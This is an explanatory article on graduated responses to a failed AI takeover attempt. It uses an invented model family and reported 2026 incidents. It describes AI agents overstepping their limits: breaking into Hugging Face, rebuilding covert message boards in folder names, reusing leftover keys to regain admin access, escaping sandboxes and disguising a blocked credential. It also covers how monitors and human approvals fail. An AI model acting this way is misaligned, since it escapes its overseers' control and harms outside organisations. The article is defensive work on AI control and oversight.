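# Graduated responses to an AI takeover attempt: the steps between business as usual and withdrawing a whole model family

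## Takeover attempts, model families and the two extreme responses

An AI takeover attempt is an effort by an AI system to gain lasting power over people or institutions against their will. Most writing on the subject is about how to prevent one. But if an attempt fails and the company that built the system switches it off, somebody has to decide what to do about closely related models that are still answering customers and writing software.

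Two answers come to mind at once. The company can leave every related model in service on unchanged terms (business as usual), or it can end all use of all of them, inside the company and outside it (full withdrawal). Between the two lies a graduated response: a set of measures of rising severity that the company chooses to fit the evidence and adjusts as the evidence changes. "Rising severity" is the customary shorthand and, as will appear, a loose one. Five measures, or steps, cover most of the ground:

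- restricting what the models may do on their own and with which tools;
- pausing the models that work unsupervised while chat continues;
- serving only users whose identity and purpose the company has checked;
- halting further training of the related models;
- a pause across the whole industry.

No takeover attempt has come to light. Current knowledge of how to respond to one comes from smaller events, most of them in 2026, and from analogy.

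### What would count as an attempt

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes takeover as a danger that arises once AI systems can outsmart people and have goals that conflict with human interests. Such systems may prefer a world they control, and may disempower the humans trying to control them. The worst version is a hypothetical story in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats. In it, the system gathers resources and influence until it can confidently overpower humanity, and only then makes its move, leaving nobody to plan a response. A graduated response is possible only if the system moves too early or somebody notices its preparations.

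A failed takeover attempt might look modest. For example, a model might copy itself to computers that its maker does not control, or plant hidden access in the software that is supposed to monitor it. Either act is a takeover attempt if the model's aim is lasting power over people who have not agreed to it. A model that wipes a database by mistake has caused harm but has not attempted a takeover. A model that breaks into a computer to finish an assigned task comes closer to attempting one, and the real cases of 2026 are roughly of this kind.

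### Weights, copies and relatives

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, even without its maker's consent, and one file is enough to run thousands of copies at once.

Training a leading model takes a large concentration of specialised chips, which few places have. Containing a model that is already catastrophically dangerous would mean extending restrictions to the hardware that could run it, which *The Closing Window* (2026) calls "a substantially harder task than restricting training". The difference matters most for models that can do AI research, because they could drive rapid progress through inference alone.

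Most people use a model as a chatbot, which answers and then waits. An agent is a model that uses tools to take many actions with little human approval. Depending on its tool permissions, it may run code, reach a network, change files or spend money. The harness is the software around the model that sets its instructions, tools and checks, and the same weights can be a chatbot in one harness and an agent in another. Companies also use their models in-house for research, testing and coding, sometimes with no plan to release them. This is called internal deployment, and customers don't see it.

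Models linked by descent form a model family, or lineage. An invented one will serve as the running example. A company has five models under the name Rowan:

- Rowan Base is the original large model, which learned from a vast quantity of text. No customer uses it directly.
  - Rowan Chat is Base with further training for conversation. The public uses it.
    - Rowan Code is Chat after months of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for how well its attempts at tasks turn out) on programming work. It runs as an agent on customers' computers.
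    - Rowan Mini is a small model that learned by imitating Chat's answers, a process called distillation. Anyone can download its weights.
  - Rowan Research is Base after a great deal more reinforcement learning. It is the most capable of the five and runs only inside the company, as an agent that helps to build the next generation. Its own training continues, and every few days the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights as they stand.

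Suppose Rowan Research makes the attempt. Over a weekend it copies its weights to rented servers and alters the logs that the security team reads. Staff notice on Monday and shut it down. The other four are now sibling models: members of the same family, not themselves known to have misbehaved. (Base is strictly a parent, but it poses the same problem.)

How worried to be about the other models depends on when in training the fault entered, which nobody knows on Monday morning. If it came from Base, all five models may have it. If it came from the reinforcement learning that turned Base into Research, Chat and Code may be free of it, although Code went through similar training of its own. Mini's risk is harder to judge because it has separate weights and learned from Chat indirectly.

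Product names can be a poor guide to real model families. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that these were one model. Fable was Mythos behind classifiers, automatic filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Any decision about the weights of one would therefore have applied to the other.

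### The nearest real events

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as a system of AI agents with no human visibly directing it. The company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking a test.

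The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards, to see the most its models could do, and meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined in as well, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The sequence of events, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), began well before the break-in:

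| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, repairs the software involved and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through several of its clusters |
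| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The harm was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and data it hosts.

Early accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, described the agents as breaking in to steal the answers. The best evidence on motive is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those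 agents had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers as a motive, but agrees that in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had the right answer, with no gain in their scores. In the same August report, the company called the incident a "warning shot".

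The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In 141,006 test runs it found six, making up three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The cause described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was more mundane than at OpenAI. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm they did have access, and they mistook real companies for part of the simulation.

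The three models responded differently as evidence mounted that the systems were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking real systems and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but talked itself out of it, partly because the clocks read 2026. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

None of these were takeover attempts. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing mark, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Lasting power over anybody would not have helped these models. But they used methods that a takeover would also need. OpenAI found agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials to benefit the group.

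Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra thinks a full takeover would also require a hidden and lasting foothold inside the AI company, in which agents keep themselves running, disable the monitoring, and draw each newer model into the group until the company depends on them. The percentage is an impression, and commenters on the essay doubted that the later stages could follow soon. But the account is useful here because it describes the danger passing from one model to its successors and siblings.

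### Why neither extreme works

In the Rowan example, under business as usual, the company switches off Rowan Research on Monday morning and changes nothing else. Rowan Code keeps running programs on customers' machines, and it may have the same disposition that Research has just shown. Switching off the copies that staff know about also doesn't stop the copy on the rented servers, which may still find a way to communicate with agents inside the company.

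After the trouble of 5 July, OpenAI blocked a route that the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the damaged software. This was a competent repair of the infrastructure, but it did not deal with the models, because the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board that a colleague's team had seen in May. The tests resumed, the agents had a new message board by 8 July, and the break-in began on 11 July.

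Agents can also pressure each other into taking part, so a sibling that would never have started anything may still join in. OpenAI recorded one agent hesitating because Hugging Face was outside the task. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Others refused and left.

Business as usual is the more likely extreme because of inertia. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, ranging from misinformation to physical injury, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them.

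Full withdrawal, by contrast, removes services that people rely on because of evidence about one model out of five. Judging all Claude models by the conduct of Opus 4.7 would have been wrong about the newest one, according to the little evidence available, though Anthropic notes that its three accidental cases are not a controlled comparison. Two different models took part in the OpenAI incident, however, which suggests that related models may share a fault. Neither company's experience supports a general rule about whether models in the same family share faults.

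The closest real case to a withdrawal came in June 2026, though not because of a takeover attempt. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of both models to 1 July, nineteen days after the order. This was still far short of full withdrawal in the sense used here, because the company's other models stayed in service and customers could fall back on them. If the whole Rowan family were withdrawn, customers would have to go to a competitor or do without.

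Withdrawing a model does more harm the more people depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many people had built anything on either. When other firms have built a model into their products, shutting it down can break those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. Withdrawal also harms defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attackers' logs with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own machines. An attacker who already has a copy of a model is unaffected when a company withdraws its services.

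The company can stop serving Rowan Mini, but it cannot recall the downloads or control whatever Rowan Research left on the rented servers. "Full" withdrawal therefore covers only what the company controls. It may still be the right choice for a day or two, while nobody can tell which related models share the fault. As a standing policy it is expensive, and a company that expects to lose that much money has a reason to decide that an incident was not really a takeover attempt.

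### Corrections short of shutdown

The idea of preparing milder measures in advance is older than any of these events. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed it from cybersecurity, where teams write response plans before they need them. They proposed that developers of the most advanced models keep ready a toolbox with five compartments:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some or serving only an approved list;
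- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far a model may set its own sub-goals;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software;
- shutdown, which runs from removal from the market to destroying the model.

A developer can combine these responses. In one of the paper's invented cases, criminals and political operatives run swarms of agents on a company's model. The company brings back an hourly cap on requests for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. According to the paper, removal may also have to include earlier versions of a model if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

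The toolbox has gaps as a response to a takeover attempt. It applies to models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, and O'Brien and colleagues say the restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. Because it deals with deployed models, it offers little help with Rowan Research if no customer has used that model, and it does not cover stopping the training of the next model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss power-seeking by the model itself mainly as a reason for shutdown.

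Companies have since loosely adopted parts of the idea. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for reducing access, rolling back to an earlier version, pausing development "when necessary" and, as a last resort, removing the model from the market. The evaluators complained that the framework did not specify what would trigger a pause or a removal.

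### Five steps, three dangers

After a failed takeover attempt, the company faces three dangers that call for different responses. The model or a sibling may be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. People may misuse a capable model, including people who learn from the news what it can do. And the next model in the family may be worse than this one, particularly if Rowan Research helped build it. The table compares how the five steps address these dangers, using the Rowan family as an example. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

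| Step | What it restricts | Main danger it addresses | What keeps running | How fast the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting autonomy and tools | Tool permissions: running code, reaching networks, spending money, changing files | A misaligned model | All the siblings, with fewer powers | Hours; these are settings the company controls |
| Pausing agents only | Long unsupervised work, by customers' copies of Rowan Code and by agents inside the company | A misaligned model | Rowan Chat and other uses in which a person reads each answer | Hours to days, since someone must check the half-finished jobs |
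| Limiting access to vetted users | Who may use the models | Misuse by people | Service to approved users, and all internal deployment | Hours to reopen the service; longer to win back users who have left |
| Halting training of the family | New checkpoints and successors | Worse successors | Every existing model, inside and outside the company | Days, from the last checkpoint, but the lost time is gone |
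| Industry-wide pause | Training of more capable models at every leading company | Worse successors, including rivals' | Every existing model at every company | Months by agreement; much less if one company breaks ranks |

These times cover only the switching itself. Deciding that it is safe to switch takes longer, as the June suspension showed. Anthropic restored its models within a day of the government lifting the controls, but the controls had lasted eighteen days, and Perez notes that they ended only after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass.

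Hardly any of the measures in the table include the ones above them, so the rows do not form a ladder. One measure is clearly more severe than another only if it stops everything the other stops, and only one pair comes close. Pausing agents does most of what restricting tools would do, because a paused agent cannot use its tools. Vetting customers has no effect on Rowan Research, whose users are the company's own staff. Halting training may cost more than all three measures above it, but it does not limit what Rowan Code can do this week if Rowan Code still has its permissions. An industry-wide pause sounds like the most severe measure, but every existing Rowan model could keep working exactly as before. Full withdrawal does not include an industry-wide pause, because competitors would go on training.

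A company facing more than one of the dangers therefore has to combine steps, and may want a strict version of one and a mild version of another. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI locked away the internal model's weights and held back its largest training run, but kept its public products in service.

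## Restricting a model's autonomy and tool permissions

On the Monday after Rowan Research's attempt, the company's mildest option for Rowan Code is to keep selling it with fewer powers. Customers can still ask it to write software, but it can no longer work alone overnight, browse the open internet or use every password it finds on the machine. If Code shares Research's fault, these limits give it fewer ways to act on that fault while staff investigate.

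### Context, affordances and permissions

Staff do not yet know what Rowan Code would do if it had the chance, and they may not know for months. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose a way to work around that kind of ignorance. Researchers have not agreed which abilities and tendencies would let an AI system slip out of human control, or how strong they would have to be. The playbook therefore concentrates on things outside the model, which people can change without understanding the model at all:

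- The deployment context is the job together with the place where the system does it. Transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping the same army to choose targets.
- Affordances are the opportunities that the surroundings offer, such as an internet connection, an email account or the means to run code.
- Permissions are the actions that people have authorised the system to take with those affordances. A system may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post there.

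Discussions of tool permissions usually don't distinguish affordances from permissions, but the difference matters in an emergency. Removing an affordance also prevents uses of it that nobody has thought of, whereas removing a permission leaves the connection in place and relies on software to refuse the wrong requests.

For each affordance, Stix and colleagues would have the company ask whether the task needs it. They recommend granting only the permissions the task needs, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. Before either step, the company would decide in which contexts the model can still be used. It might leave Rowan Code with a hobbyist writing a game but withdraw it from a power company's control software. It should probably also stop using Rowan Code on its own monitoring systems, since the playbook counts AI research and development as a high-stakes context, alongside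 the military and critical infrastructure.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* suggests choosing which powers to cut by working backwards from the errors a system makes on tests drawn from its job. This method suits an unreliable system better than a deceptive one, whose dangerous actions would not show up as errors.

### Seven settings on a coding agent

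Within a given job, the company can adjust about seven settings. The values below are invented, but existing coding agents offer settings of this kind.

| Setting | Rowan Code before the attempt | Rowan Code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Runs any command and installs any software | Edits files in the project and runs commands from an approved list |
| Network | The whole internet | A few addresses that the job needs |
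| Credentials | Any password or key on the customer's machine | One short-lived key for one project |
| Unsupervised work | All night | Half an hour, then it stops and reports |
| Human approval | Almost never | Before it deletes, publishes or spends anything |
| Other agents | Swaps files and messages with any agent it meets | Talks only to helpers it started itself, over a channel the company records |
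| Automated review | Software scans sessions after they end | A second model checks each risky command before it runs |

The limit on unsupervised work has the most direct evidence behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, agents could become more likely to join the unauthorised message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent that had to stop after half an hour would have spent far less time looking for another way in.

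The same finding suggests that crude restrictions can backfire. During training, OpenAI saw agents probing their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Cutting off Rowan Code's network access makes some ordinary jobs impossible, and a persistent model may look for a way around the restriction. So the agent also needs a way to give up on a task. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

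Credentials can keep working after the agent that found them is shut down. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to become administrators again. So besides shutting down Rowan Research, the company has to cancel every key that Research could have read, and search the places that Rowan Code can read for anything Research left behind.

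Contact between agents is difficult to cut off because they can communicate without a messaging tool. The agents that METR studied did so by creating folders in a shared software store. This took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so least privilege did not prevent it. Giving each copy of Rowan Code its own store would close that channel.

When agents have a good reason to work together, the harness can check what passes between them. Claude Code checks both the task it gives a helper agent and what the helper sends back. It checks the task because the helper will treat it as a user's order, even if no user asked for it. It checks what comes back for signs that the helper was hijacked by something it read.

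### Who approves the risky actions

Asking a person first is less safe than it sounds, even though it looks like the safest setting in the table, because people stop paying attention. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness.

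An experiment in the August article is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did a coding exercise without knowing what behaviour was being measured. Partway through, one request for permission showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real customer, and Anthropic was making the case for a product. Neither limitation explains why the same kind of tester refused less often later in a session.

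About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If Rowan Code's customers behave similarly, a new default setting will not affect many of them, and the company will have to enforce the change for everyone.

People are more careful when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual actions. This is a reason for Rowan Code to ask for approval rarely, once for the whole plan and again before anything irreversible. Stix and colleagues raise the longer-term worry that an advanced system might talk poorly informed users into granting it more access. This would be easy with customers who already approve nearly everything.

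Automated review replaces most of these questions with a second model. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, but riskier actions, such as shell commands, web requests and starting a helper agent, go to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to argue for a bad action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The default rules forbid, among other things, disabling logs, hunting for usable credentials and editing the agent's own permissions. They would have covered Rowan Research's tampering with the security logs.

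The March version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

All these figures describe agents that were too eager or made honest mistakes, which is what Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch. After a takeover attempt, the reviewer also comes under suspicion. Anthropic's March version ran on one of its own Claude models, and OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). If Rowan Chat reviews Rowan Code, and both inherited a fault from Base, the reviewer may let through the actions it is meant to stop. The company would do better to rent a reviewer from outside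 the Rowan family for a while, even a weaker one.

### Watching whole sessions

A reviewer that judges one action at a time can miss a plan whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples from an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated computer it ran on) so that it could post there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential and carried on.

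OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published the account on 20 July. On the same day, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from tests run without these safeguards.

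When a monitor checks sessions matters as much as how many it covers. The March 2026 monitor that Tarre describes read sessions only after they had ended, so it could alert staff to a theft but not prevent one. By August OpenAI was monitoring sessions as they ran. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the newer system, which starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

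OpenAI says this monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a company spokesperson described this as an internal research cost, so it is a poor guide to the cost of protecting paying customers. Lighter checks can use much less compute. Claude Code's reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per action, and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for them in August.

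OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors on this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the incident is an easy test for them. Outside testers have found gaps in both companies' automated oversight of their agents.

### The repair that lasted two days

OpenAI's short-lived repair of early July was a mild version of this step. The weak point was Artifactory, a store from which agents under test could install software. Artifactory had internet access, which the agents' sandboxes were not supposed to have. On 26 June agents exploited a flaw in the store to become its administrators. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the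 network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders found an administrator account that the agents had created and plug-ins that could run commands. They revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt store came online early on 6 July. It no longer gave new research jobs a shared password, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, and accepted fewer kinds of request. Later that day three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

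At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt store. By 16:01 the agents had a message board again. They wrote their messages in folder names, which did not require a password.

In the playbook's terms, OpenAI had tightened permissions but left the affordance in place. Artifactory could still reach the internet, and the agents could still reach Artifactory, so they only had to find a request that the new rules did not cover. Clearing the old message board probably made little difference either. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the old board and the illicit internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar tricks. The habit was in the model's weights, and the same model went back to the same test with its 198 unsolved tasks.

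OpenAI did not block the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory until after 20 July. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also denied the sandboxes any outgoing traffic at first, then opened a narrower route for running code and decided job by job what else could resume. Some jobs were still waiting in mid-August, and OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research.

The first repair failed because it dealt only with the methods the agents had already used. Before reopening Rowan Code, the company should ask whether its restrictions would have stopped Rowan Research if Research had chosen a different method.

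### Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July, a day after the agents got back onto the internet. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the US Commerce Department had approved the launch after extra tests by a government centre. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity and called its safeguards the company's most robust yet. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. One had reproduced an exploit and run code on a Hugging Face server.

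OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, but kept Sol on sale. One argument for treating them differently is that the research model did most of the damage. Another is that Sol, unlike the version customers use, ran in the test without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work and with reduced safeguards generally.

OpenAI later measured how much such safeguards matter, using a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure it isn't authorized to touch during ExploitGym, the test behind the incident. It compared the light, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with the harness and instructions customers get. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness. The technical report gives the same figure for ChatGPT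 in one place, but elsewhere describes preliminary experiments with the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the propensity could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. These may be two experiments or two descriptions of one. OpenAI also ran Codex's automated reviewer over some of the agents' recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session.

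A finding like this can justify keeping a sibling in service. If Rowan Code misbehaves a hundred times less often in the harness that customers use, and a reviewer catches most of what remains, the remaining expected harm may be smaller than the harm of cutting customers off. But OpenAI's figure came out five weeks after the disclosure, and Sol was on sale throughout. To base its decision on such evidence, a company would need to have the test ready before the incident.

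The result is also limited as evidence because "can drop" describes what is possible, which may not be typical. OpenAI does not name the model it tested or give the baseline rate, and if that rate was high, a hundredfold cut may not be enough. A hundredth of the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face is about seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

The effect was smaller in a different test. In July Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks succeeded against Sol 19% of the time when it had full access in Codex and 6% of the time with automated review, a threefold reduction. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the result. The benefit of a harness evidently depends a good deal on the threat.

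The more basic difficulty is that the hundredfold result describes a model inside a harness. The weights are unchanged, and presumably so are the tendencies that the harness restrains. The model's behaviour may return to the baseline if somebody steals the weights, a software update breaks the harness, or a customer builds a product on the model with their own instructions and tools.

It is also unclear why the harness works. OpenAI's customer instructions encourage Codex to stay within bounds, and an overeager model may need only that reminder. But a model hiding an aim of its own would also behave well in the harness, because misbehaving there would get it caught, so the company can't tell from good behavior under restriction which kind of model it has. To find out, staff would have to test Rowan Code without the restrictions, in a better sandbox than the one that failed in July.

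### Uses that the restrictions do not reach

Companies have tended to restrict their customers' use of models but not their own. The July tests, for example, ran without OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the tests in which the attack began.

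In the Rowan family, the same habit would leave the wrong models unrestricted. Rowan Base has no customers and may have little or no harness. Engineers inside the company may run Rowan Code with the checks off because they slow the work down. These copies are also the closest to the weights, the training systems and the monitoring software, which would be most useful to a model trying to take over.

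OpenAI has since narrowed the exemption. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all testing in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it extended the requirement to every use with tools and restricted the model's network and tool access while development continued.

These restrictions are all software, and these models are good at finding holes in software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own framework, and say future systems may get around the blocks in ways nobody can foresee. Restrictions work best on a model that is careless or not yet good at breaking out, and are least reliable on the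 more dangerous models that are skilled and deliberate.

Restrictions are also likely to loosen over time. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen permissions as systems become more useful. For example, users at businesses that adopted Claude Code's automated review, which lets the agent work longer without interruption, completed about 25% more code changes. If Rowan Code has to stop every half hour and a rival's agent works all night, some customers will leave, and the sales staff will know that the company can lift the restrictions in an afternoon.

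## Pausing agents while leaving chat and other supervised uses running

Restrictions leave Rowan Code running and rely on software to limit what it does. If the company doubts that the software will work, it can stop the agents and leave Rowan Chat open.

Agents and chat are treated differently because agents can do much more before anybody looks. Rowan Chat's answer has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, whereas Rowan Code may take hundreds of actions between human checks. In the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in a single container to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, between a Saturday afternoon and early Sunday. Having a person approve each command, even carelessly, would have slowed the agents to a human pace and made them wait while that person slept.

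### Where agentic use begins

Products do not divide neatly into chatbots and agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) treat OpenAI's ChatGPT as the chatbot and its Codex as the agent, but acknowledge that the two overlap. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) used an external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. At that rate, a pause on all tool use would interrupt more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns.

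An assistant with web search can send information out as well as read it, because a model has to send out an address to fetch a page and can write a message into that address. OpenAI found agents passing notes to each other this way during training. On 26 May, other agents abused a service meant to give them controlled access to web pages. They used login tokens they had found exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a small relay program there, through which they could reach other sites. During a pause, Rowan Chat can safely keep searching only if it searches pages the company has already stored and cannot fetch addresses of its own choosing.

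How well a person can supervise agents also depends on how many are running and for how long. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, but an employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equal to three agents running around the clock and more than anyone could read. Outside the company, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once in the week studied, so a limit of one agent per person would barely affect most customers.

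The question that settles most cases is whether a person reads the output, and could refuse it, before it has an effect. Applied to the Rowan models, it gives roughly these answers:

| Use | During the pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan Chat drafts a letter | Continues | The user reads it before sending it |
| Rowan Chat searches the web | Continues, on stored pages only | Live requests can carry messages out |
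| Rowan Chat runs a calculation in code | Continues, if the sandbox has no network and the company wipes it afterwards | The code can reach nothing else |
| Rowan Code asks before each command | Doubtful | The user may approve without reading |
| Rowan Code works through the night | Stops | Nobody is watching |
| Rowan Chat prepares a report every morning on a schedule | Stops if the report goes out automatically | No person starts it or checks it |
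| A shop's software emails Rowan Chat's answers straight to customers | Stops | The model has no tools, but nobody reads the answers first |

The shop is easy to miss because its model is an ordinary chatbot with no tool permissions, which the customer's own software has turned into an agent.

A coding assistant that asks before each command is harder to classify. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, and Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users letting the tool work without approving each step, though they also interrupt it more often on complex tasks. The company could keep this mode open if it removed the option to switch approval off and ended the session when the user stopped responding. The approvals would then mainly limit how fast the agent could work. A stricter version would print each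 command and leave the user to run it, so the agent would work like a chatbot.

### Making the cut

The company can pause agents in its own products, but separating them from chat has become harder. Sacra's analyst profile *Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chat product with Cowork, its agent for office work. Users can now delegate a long task or schedule a recurring one without choosing a separate agent interface. To pause agents in a merged product, a company has to switch off individual functions, and it needs to build those switches beforehand.

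Many customers' software sends requests to the model through a programming interface (API), and the company may not know whether those requests come from an agent. Along with the text, a request can include a list of tools the model can call. To call one, the model replies with the tool's name and inputs. The customer's software then runs the tool and sends the result back to the model in the next request. An agent repeats this loop many times, but the company's servers receive only a series of requests.

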